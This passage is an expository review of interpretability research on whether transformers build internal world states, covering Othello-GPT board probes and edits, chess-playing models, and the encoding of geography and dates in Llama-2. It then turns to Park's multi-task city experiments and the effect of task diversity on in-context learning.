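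In Othello, the latent state is the content of the 64 squares, and each set of legal moves is a partial view of it. If a player can legally move to a corner, at least one of the three lines from that corner starts with one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. The move's legality does not show which line this is or how many discs the move would capture. If a move to a square is illegal, the square may be occupied, or it may be empty with nothing to capture. Finding the legal moves therefore amounts to 60 yes-or-no tasks about the same board, one for each playable square.

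A transformer's attention layers can go back to the full list of moves at every turn, so the arguments about limited memory do not show that it must encode this board. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no explicit information that C4 is next to C5, that there are two colours or that discs flip. The network was trained only to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

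To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new network's error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%. Different move orders can lead to the same board, so some of the positions may have appeared in its training data. But it could not have memorised the games themselves, because none of them were in that data.

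### Finding the board and changing it

Li and colleagues looked for the board by fitting a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, while probes on an untrained network were wrong only about 26% of the time. The untrained network's result reflects the input, since a square is full exactly when its token has appeared in the move list or it is one of the four central squares. A probe that identified the full squares but guessed their colours would be wrong half of 53%, or 26.5%, of the time, so that result requires almost no information about colour.

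Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, and their error was at least 20%. Probes with a hidden layer had an error of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one. This gap is the evidence that training produced an encoding of the board.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this encoding, by editing it in several steps.

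1. They ran the network on a partial game and used the probe to decode the board.
2. They chose one square, say E6, and a new content for it, such as black instead of white. From the rules, they worked out which moves would be legal on the new board.
3. Starting at the fourth layer, they adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the probe's error on the new board. The weights of the network and the probe stayed fixed.
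4. The next layer partly undid the edit, because it still drew on unedited activations from earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit after every remaining layer.
5. If N moves were legal on the new board, they took the network's N likeliest moves and counted the illegal ones, plus the legal ones that were missing.

Over 1,000 positions, the network's original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when judged against the new board. After the edits, the average fell to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the new board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence, because even a table indexed by the whole board would have no entry for a position that never occurs.

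### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear, since linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the problem was the choice of labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes were right 99.6% of the time with these labels, compared with about 75% with black and white labels.

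To see why the labels matter, suppose one direction in the activations has a high value whenever the disc on E6 is "mine". A high value means the disc is black on Black's turns and white on White's turns, so over a whole game the direction is almost useless for predicting colour. Recovering the colour requires combining this value with whose turn it is, which takes a hidden layer rather than just a weighted sum.

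A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong variable. Both labellings contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, but "mine" and "yours" make the task simpler because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players. This fits the idea that networks tend to find variables that simplify their tasks, even if people would describe the environment differently.

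The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer, instead of adjusting the activations step by step. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

These probes treat every square separately, with 192 directions for 64 squares and three possible contents. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) instead fitted a probe with one code for each square, one code for each content and a rule for combining them. It was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes. Most of this reduction is automatic, because the probabilities of the three contents add up to 1, so two numbers determine them. The rest comes from coding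 each square with 52 numbers instead of 64, which is only a modest amount of sharing between squares. The square codes also followed the rows and columns of the board, and edits to several squares at once still worked.

The network may not always need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the fully correct board, and did so more often towards the end of the game. They suggest that simpler clues may be enough once few squares are empty. But the board representation still influenced predictions in endgames, where editing it left an average of only 0.11 errors in the predicted moves.

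A network can encode the board without using it to make predictions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network encodes the Othello board linearly, but only deeper networks use that encoding to make predictions.

### Many small rules

In 2024, researchers tried to reverse-engineer how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. Their best guess was that it adds up the effects of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, and has no general procedure for flipping discs. They could not rule out that it also has one.

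*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one of these rules. If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, a neuron in the second layer pushes the encodings of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This update is right if the move captured B4 and C4, because D4 must then hold a disc of the same colour as A4, and B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the next player's opponent. It can be wrong, because the move may have captured discs along a diagonal instead, and later layers then correct the encodings. The rule applies only to these cells, so the same pattern in another row needs a separate rule.

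The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. A move is legal if the board contains at least one of several patterns. Each pattern is an unbroken line of opposing discs that starts next to the square being played and ends at one of the player's own discs. A corner has 18 such patterns, because the line can run in three directions and contain one to six opposing discs. There are 1,036 patterns across the whole board.

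The researchers searched three of the later layers for single neurons that were active when, and only when, the board contained one of a group of patterns for a particular move. For 75.2% of the patterns, they found a neuron that did this almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. (The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) With a threshold of 0.9, the figure rose to 90.6%.

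This looks more like a collection of memorised cases than a single board updated after every move. However, a transformer of this depth may have no shorter method available, because an ordinary program updates one board up to 60 times in a row and Othello-GPT has only eight layers.

Suppose the network finishes computing each board in its sixth layer. That layer can use only what the first five layers computed for earlier moves, so it cannot start from the completed board of the previous move. The seventh layer could use that board, but by then the current board is already complete. The network therefore has to use partly computed boards to determine which discs flip, and rules that are usually right are a natural way to do this. The network would need many copies of even a general capture rule, because it has to check every square at once. This informal argument does not rule out a more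 compact method.

Even if the local-rules account is correct, the network can still have a shared state. Hundreds of local rules can all adjust one encoding of the square D4, and every neuron that checks a line through D4 can use that encoding. The network would then compute the board with something like a lookup table but store the result as one shared state. The edits support this, since changing the encoding of a single square changes the predicted moves as the rules of the game require.

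The 1,036 patterns differ from a table of whole positions, which would need an entry for each of the more than 10²⁸ ways to fill the 60 playable squares. The patterns are the complete rule for legal moves, written out case by case, so together they identify the legal moves correctly on any board, including boards that no game can produce. The rules that compute the board are each only usually right, so they have no such guarantee.

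*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that although Othello-GPT's top prediction is almost always legal, the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises as a game goes on, reaching 7.1% by the 58th move. This may be because late boards depend on long histories of flips, which give imperfect rules more chances to produce errors.

Later work supports the local-rules account only in part. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activity with a small decision tree, using the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow longer rules or contribute to computations spread over many neurons.

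Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons linked to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with only 8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But even when the pattern matched, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

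*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes that the attention layers copy the colour of each square from earlier moves, which would let the network reuse partly finished boards. Its author also tested whether neurons follow one particular set of rules for flipping discs, and found that they did not. The author calls this result "mild evidence against" the local-rules account.

### Other networks and conflicting rules

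Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs and sizes on Othello, because a result from one network might be peculiar to that network. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With two million games, the error rates were between 8% and 17%. Versions pretrained on ordinary text usually did no better, and often did worse. Producing two legal moves in a row was harder, with error rates of about 3% to 6% even after training on all the games.

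Yuan and Søgaard also looked for mappings to align one model's activations with another's. After alignment, similarity between models ranged from 69% to 97%, which they regard as strong evidence that the models learn a common board. But the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so what the models shared was probably not an accurate representation of the board.

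Training one network on two games tests sharing more directly. In the experiments by Chawla and colleagues, where probes from one game could edit the board in another, one pair consisted of an ordinary game and a scrambled version with the same rules but different tokens for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. When Chawla and colleagues applied a single rotation to the network's activations during an ordinary game, the network predicted the correct moves for the scrambled version.

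This result falls between a shared state and a per-task state. The network uses different directions for the two versions, so a probe for one would not work on the other. But a simple rule converts one encoding into the other, which is not true of unrelated maps.

Another pair of games had conflicting rules. In the variant, a capture flips only the two discs at the ends of the captured line, so the same list of moves can produce different boards once a move captures three or more discs in a line. The network encoded squares that rarely differed between the games in nearly the same way, and its encodings differed more for squares that differed more often. In the last layer, how often a square differed explained 95% of the variation in how much its encodings differed.

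A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers helped determine which rules the network applied. Chawla and colleagues tested this on move lists that were legal in both games, considering only next moves that were legal in just one. Before editing, the network gave 48% of the probability on these next moves to those legal in ordinary Othello. Editing the components in one direction raised this share to 68%, and editing them in the other lowered it to 1%. This network uses mostly the same representation of the board for both games, with a separate mechanism for where the rules differ.

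The network did not always encode both boards. In a third game, a capture removes discs from the board, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Out of 20 million random games of this kind, only about 19 would still be legal Othello games after ten moves. A long list of moves that fitted both games had therefore almost certainly come from Othello, so encoding the board under the other rules would rarely have helped the network. On such lists, a probe decoded the Othello board with about 99% accuracy, but the other board with only 67%.

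Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games, always in equal proportions and with one architecture. Large language models learn from many more sources, in very unequal amounts, so they may share less or divide their representations differently.

### Chess

The Othello experiments built on *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), which tested transformers without examining their activations. The researchers wrote each move as a starting square followed by a finishing square. When they gave a network a partial game followed by "f1", its next token showed where it would move the piece on f1. A network trained on 200,000 games chose a legal square 97.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% for one trained on 15,000.

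In some versions, Toshniwal and colleagues also inserted a letter for the type of piece before a random selection of the training moves. They could then give the network a partial game followed by "N", for knight, and see which square it predicted. After training on 200,000 games, it located the type of piece that moved next with 100% accuracy, and other movable pieces with 99.6% accuracy.

These letters are an extra view of the same board, and they helped most when data was scarce. With 15,000 games, they raised the share of legal finishing squares from 74.0% to 88.4%. With 200,000 games, they made no real difference (97.0% with the letters and 97.7% without). The argument from pooling tasks predicts this pattern, since an extra task matters less when data is plentiful.

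Answering two kinds of question correctly still does not show that the network uses a single representation of the board for both. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, cannot settle this either, because it trains networks to output the full position after every move. It can show which architectures are able to track a chess position, but not whether a network would do so without being trained to.

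Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether networks trained to predict the next character in 16 million games between human players represent the board. The larger, 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the content of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network of the same size.

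In the editing test, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves before the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. Some of the remaining errors may be side effects of the edit, because in one example removing a pawn also made the encodings of other pawns less distinct.

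In Othello, the methods that Nanda and colleagues used gave poor results on a network trained on human games, and Cao and colleagues cite evidence that such a network does not consistently treat the same board as the same state. Karvonen suspected that the data set was too small. The chess networks trained on about 120 times as many games, and their success suggests that a network can learn an editable representation of the board from human games, not only from random moves.

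Human games also depend on the players' skill, a latent variable that random games lack. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then had the network play against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, from positions reached by 20 random moves. Adding a direction for high skill to the network's activations raised its score from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the same edit raised its score only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

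One explanation is that random opening moves resemble the play of weak players, so the network predicts that weak moves will follow. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network's predictions therefore seem to depend on an estimate of the players' skill as well as on the position.

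## Maps of places and dates inside trained networks

Ordinary text doesn't follow exact rules as a board game does, and no short program can compute its next word. Researchers looking for a latent state in large language models have therefore used facts that are easy to check, such as where places are and when people died.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and made further lists for the United States and New York City. Three other lists gave dates for historical figures, creative works (songs, films and books) and newspaper headlines.

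They ran each name through a model, recorded the activations at its last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. Each name produced between 4,096 and 8,192 activations per layer, enough for a probe to memorise many of the names it was fitted on, so they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They tested the probes on names left out of the fitting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain.

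| Names | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Creative works (release date) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of a model's layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones.

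Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. The models seem to compute a location whenever they process a place name, which makes sense if they have to prepare for any question that might follow. But putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes much less accurate, so the encoding was not completely stable.

### A map or a list of countries

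These results do not show that a model has a map, because it might encode only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn the coordinates of each country and place every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested for it by fitting probes on data that excluded one country, then applying them to places in that country.

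Gurnee and Tegmark measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving a country out of the probe's training data raised the error for places in that country from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude. They could not rule out that the model instead uses a hierarchy of regional labels, such as "Western Europe".

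They also left out whole types of place, such as natural landmarks. This raised the largest model's error only from 0.11 to 0.15, so different types of place seem to share much of the same encoding.

### Geography from word statistics

A rival explanation is that the probes detect which words tend to appear together. Texts about neighbouring towns mention the same rivers, languages and institutions, so a model that learned only these associations would give neighbouring towns similar activations.

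Much evidence shows that word associations contain geographic information. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrence, and a 2012 study recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Later researchers predicted coordinates from word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to appear near. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that three early language models predicted city coordinates no better than word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this earlier work limited because it used few cities and small models.

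Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, answered that objection by testing word vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. One method averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Another used one vector per Wikipedia article, which avoids confusing places that share a name.

| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
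| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

The article vectors have an advantage because the researcher supplies the correct article and the lists of places come from Wikipedia. They still show that a high R² is possible without processing the name in context.

R² is also a poor measure of how detailed a map is. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average location of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.36 with true latitude and 0.24 with true longitude. The word-vector explanation is still incomplete, because the article vectors matched Pythia's R² but had twice its median error, and Llama-2 was more precise than Pythia.

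When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the average location of the missing places. This is a harder test than leaving out a country, because a missing country usually still has neighbours in the data.

Tests of newer models have not settled the question. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and compared the descriptions with Airbnb listings. Without further training, two of the models scored below a description picked at random from other listings, and the third scored only slightly above. The low scores may partly reflect style, since the scoring rewards text that resembles a listing.

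Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on listings from some parts of each city. Models given coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions of locations they had already seen, but models given a continuous encoding of location did better in areas missing from the training data. A model can treat a coordinate written as text as an arbitrary label for a stored description, so good recall is weak evidence that it has learned a map.

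### Why word statistics contain maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word vectors contain maps and timelines. Suppose that words i and j appear near each other with probability P(i, j), and that their individual probabilities are P(i) and P(j). Simple word-vector models learn, approximately, from

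log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))],

which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work from 2025 showed that the main directions of the resulting vectors are the strongest patterns, or leading eigenvectors, in the table of these values.

For the months of the year, the value in the table depends mainly on how far apart two months are. For example, January and February appear together about as often as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. It makes each row a shifted copy of the row above, so the table's strongest patterns are waves. If the slowest waves are the strongest, month number t gets the coordinates cos(30° × t) and sin(30° × t), which puts the twelve months on a circle with December next to January. Faster waves add smaller ripples to this circle.

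Historical years do not repeat, so they form a curve with two ends. The slowest wave rises steadily from one end to the other, so a linear probe can use it to estimate the year. Faster waves make the estimate more precise. With r waves, the squared error falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. Halving the squared error therefore takes about twice as many waves for a timeline and four times as many for a map. The predicted patterns for months, years and American states closely matched those in word vectors and large language models.

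The circle of months remained even when the researchers deleted all the data on months appearing together. Many other words are seasonal, and they provide enough information to put the months in order. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August". Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, the time of year, that makes each word more common around its own season. How often two words appear together then depends only on the gap between their seasons.

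The latent state and the word statistics are therefore compatible explanations of where the map comes from, because the state gives the statistics this form. The two explanations differ on what the map is for. A model that only summarises which words go together will contain a map even if it never uses the map to answer a question. Similarly, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that networks built maps of graphs although a table would have been about as compact.

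The theory also suggests that Barenholtz's continent test may be too strict. If activations follow waves, a linear probe fitted to some continents can fail on another even though the activations encode its location.

Karkada and colleagues proved their results for fixed word vectors, but they point out that language models also adjust to context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer.

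### Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires

Only interventions can show whether a model uses its map. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the activations of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, as it completed sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of". They used a probe's gradients to push each city's activations towards or away from its true coordinates.

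Pushing the activations away from the true location reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while pushing them towards it raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best performance. The large drop is weak evidence for a map, because activations can be pushed away from the true location without limit, and doing so may have produced activations that later layers could not process.

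In another edit, they changed Tokyo's activations so that the probe would place it in Buenos Aires, and measured the effect with a classifier trained to predict countries from the model's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if location matters, but the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer. In Othello, by contrast, edits to the model's internal board removed almost all errors in the predicted moves.

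*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical assessment of this work, points out that Chen and colleagues tested only changes in how well the activations matched real geography. Damaging some other structure in the activations might have had similar effects.

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened more narrowly, on single neurons. Fixing a date-related neuron at different values in the smallest Llama-2 model changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out. When they set a location-related neuron to zero, predictions worsened most in passages about climate types. These neurons affect the output, but a neuron for "tropical" or "the 1980s" could do the same without being part of a map or timeline.

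The evidence is somewhat better for positions that a model has to work out from its prompt. According to *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), replacing middle-layer activations in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reliably shifted its answers towards those for a different spatial arrangement. But linear probes reached an R² of at most 0.40, and the encoding was neither persistent nor unified across tasks.

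Experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Gurnee and Tegmark show that language models encode approximate locations and that related activations affect some answers. They do not show that the models use one map for many kinds of question, because neither group tested whether moving a city on such a map changes its distances, directions and country together.

### Seven tasks about the same cities

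Real text makes it hard to separate the effect of the world from the effect of how people write about it. Park's experiment avoids this problem because the cities have random codes and only the seven tasks connect them. Besides distance, compass direction and crossing, the tasks cover the angle formed by three cities, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a polygon, and whether a city lies inside the outline of a group of others.

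Park first trained a separate network on each task. All except the crossing network performed well. Linear probes recovered the coordinates from each of them, but their internal arrangements looked very different. The distance network arranged the cities in thread-like strands, the angle network in a two-dimensional sheet, and the compass network in separate clusters.

Park used CKA to compare pairs of networks. CKA measures how similar every pair of cities is in each network's activations, then compares the two sets of similarities. Rotating a map or changing its overall size does not change the score, so the differences between networks cannot come from orientation or scale alone, which some tasks do not determine.

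Among the networks that learned their single task, similarity scores between networks trained on different tasks were as low as 0.48. After training on two tasks, every pair of networks scored above 0.84, including pairs with no task in common. The average for those pairs levelled off at about 0.85 in the last three layers, whether each network had two tasks or three. A network trained on distance and area therefore arranged the cities much like one trained on compass directions and perimeters. Networks trained on the same two tasks from different random starting weights also became more alike.

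Park attributes this to the variety of tasks, since the single-task networks were also accurate and their representations had stopped changing early in training. But each extra task also added a million new lines of data, so networks with more tasks saw more distinct questions, even though all the networks processed the same total number of lines.

Combining tasks also made the map easier to find. In the network trained on all seven tasks, plotting the activations along their directions of greatest variation showed a recognisable world map, without a probe. Park also suggests that a network can learn the crossing task only alongside another task because the other task supplies coordinates that the network can use for crossing.

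### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Park's experiment tests one part of a broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Images and text are both projections of the same world, so a vision model and a language model should come to represent it similarly. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

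Huh and colleagues measured similarity by checking which items each network places closest together. If two networks share three of an item's ten nearest neighbours, the score for that item is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. For captioned pictures, the nearest neighbours in better language models also matched those in vision models more closely.

Huh and colleagues partly explain why different networks learn similar representations with the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Park's results fit this hypothesis, but it doesn't predict how quickly that number falls as tasks are added. Vafidis and colleagues argue that what matters is whether the tasks together cover the whole latent state.

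Huh and colleagues acknowledge that views that contain different information may never produce identical representations. Touch, for example, reveals an object's shape but not its colour.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) questioned the evidence for convergence by showing that larger models can look more alike by chance. With d activations per item and n items, two unrelated networks have an expected CKA of up to about d/n, so wider networks score higher. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models' best match is likely to score higher.

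Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one network and measuring how much similarity remained. Afterwards, the trend towards similar overall arrangements largely disappeared. The same items were still neighbours across networks, but the distances between them differed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, so the question remains open.

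Some of the similarity also comes from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. In trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to how the models reasoned. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, that similar representations do not establish a single underlying reality. It considers the weaker claim that models share a statistical description of whatever produced their data.

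These criticisms apply much less to Park's comparison. Park compared networks of the same size and architecture at the same layers. With 256 activations for each of about 4,500 cities, chance would produce a CKA of no more than about 0.06. Similarity rose when the networks learned a second task, which neither chance nor architecture can explain.

### Sharing inside one network

Similarity between networks is different from sharing within one. Two identical networks that each contain seven separate maps would have a CKA of 1, even though neither shares anything between its tasks. Two networks that each use a single map for every task could score lower if one map is badly stretched. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about similarity between networks, while the arguments from pooling examples and description length are about sharing within a network.

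A minor check in Park's paper bears more directly on sharing. When a network had learned two or three tasks, it encoded a city almost identically whichever task name came before the city. So the network does not switch encodings between tasks, unlike the recurrent network of Vafidis and colleagues, which did so when it knew the question in advance. But a city's activations could still contain several maps side by side, with each readout using a different one. Editing the activations could show whether there is one map or several, but Park instead tested sharing by adding new cities.

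### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

Park invented 100 cities, placed them in the Atlantic Ocean and called the region Atlantis. Park then took the network already trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on 100,000 questions of a single type, each involving at least one Atlantis city. The data also included some of the original questions, to stop the network from forgetting them. Finally, Park tested the network on all seven types of question about the new cities.

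A network that stored each new city in a shared map should be able to answer every type of question about it. The network was trained on about a thousand distance questions for each Atlantis city, more than enough to determine the city's position, but it could then answer only distance questions about Atlantis. Training on angles instead substantially improved its answers to every type of question.

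Adding distance questions even hurt performance. Park fine-tuned the network on every pair of tasks, expecting each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance consistently fell short. For example, a probe fitted on ordinary cities located the Atlantis cities reasonably well when the network had trained on angles and compass directions, but failed completely when it had trained on distances and perimeters. Overall, errors in locating Atlantis were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning included distance.

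A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed the new cities as accurately as any others, so the location itself was not the problem. A lack of capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because a network with about four times as many parameters had trouble with distance too.

Park's explanation is that training changes whatever weights reduce the error fastest, and these changes do not have to use the map the network uses for existing cities. A new city can have an encoding that gives the right distances but lies off the sheet of activations that holds the other cities. The compass readout was never trained on such encodings, so it gives wrong answers. Park describes this as a difference between the forward pass, in which a network computes its answers, and the backward pass, which determines how training changes its weights. A network can therefore use one shared state for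 all its tasks and still learn something new without updating that state for all of them.

Another possibility is that the distance task relied partly on a separate encoding all along, which would be an example of the fractured representation that Kumar and colleagues describe. In support of this, distance produced the most unusual arrangement when trained alone, and the similarity between two single-task networks partly predicted how well learning about Atlantis transferred between their tasks. Park calls the evidence correlational and does not identify the mechanism.

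The experiment used small networks of a single architecture, and some large language models have named a city after training on scattered distances to it. Still, the result weakens the case for one expected benefit of a shared state, the pooling of examples across tasks. Pooling works only if every task's examples improve the same representation. That seems to have happened when Park's network learned all its tasks together from the start, but not when it later learned about new cities from distances alone.

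## How much variety it takes to move from memorising to a shared state

Park's network was trained on about a thousand distance questions for each Atlantis city and still could not use those cities in its other tasks, so a large amount of data does not guarantee a shared state. Several groups have varied the amount and diversity of training data separately and recorded when a network switches between memorising and a more general solution.

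### Regression problems in a prompt

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on small prediction problems, each with eight hidden coefficients. The transformer receives up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and an answer, which is the sum of the numbers weighted by the coefficients, plus noise. It predicts each answer from the examples before it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the network learns from its input without any change to its weights. The coefficients are the latent state, and each example is a view of them.

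The training data used only M different sets of coefficients, although the inputs and the noise were new each time. A memorising solution stores all M sets and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. A general solution, ridge regression, allows for any coefficients. Both estimate the latent state. The memorising solution has the lowest possible training error, but it does badly on new problems because it gives zero probability to any state outside its list.

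The transformer behaved like the memorising solution when trained on up to about 64 problems, and moved gradually towards ridge regression as the number of problems increased. Raventós and colleagues gave the transformer more examples of the same problems and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 problems. The extra training brought the transformer closer to memorising below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training error there.

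Doubling the number of coefficients roughly doubled the threshold, whereas the number of problems needed to cover the space of possible problems grows exponentially, so the training problems did not simply fill that space. A smaller transformer switched to the general solution between 2,048 and 4,096 problems, and stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold. Limits on a network's size or weights therefore seem to favour the general solution.

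### Fit against complexity

It is odd that training should settle on a solution with more error than necessary. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it by a trade-off much like the one in a two-part code. On their account, the log odds that a network memorises are

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the error of the memorising solution is, and ΔK reflects how much more complex that solution is. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. They then fitted three constants, γ, α and an exponent that converts compressed size into a penalty.

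Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network favours the general solution. Later the first term catches up and the network starts to memorise. The two terms are equal when

N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were ½, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would delay the switch by a factor of four. Adding problems increases ΔK, because the list to memorise gets longer. It also reduces ΔL, because a very long list barely improves prediction. With enough problems, the switch comes too late for an ordinary training run to reach it, so there appears to be a threshold in the number of problems.

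For regression, the formula matched the trained networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97, and it did about as well in two other settings. The penalty on a solution's complexity shrank as networks got wider, so wider networks memorised more.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the report by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to the general solution. In a simpler setting, where the network had to estimate the mix of coloured balls in an urn, they saw it drift slowly towards memorising even at high diversity.

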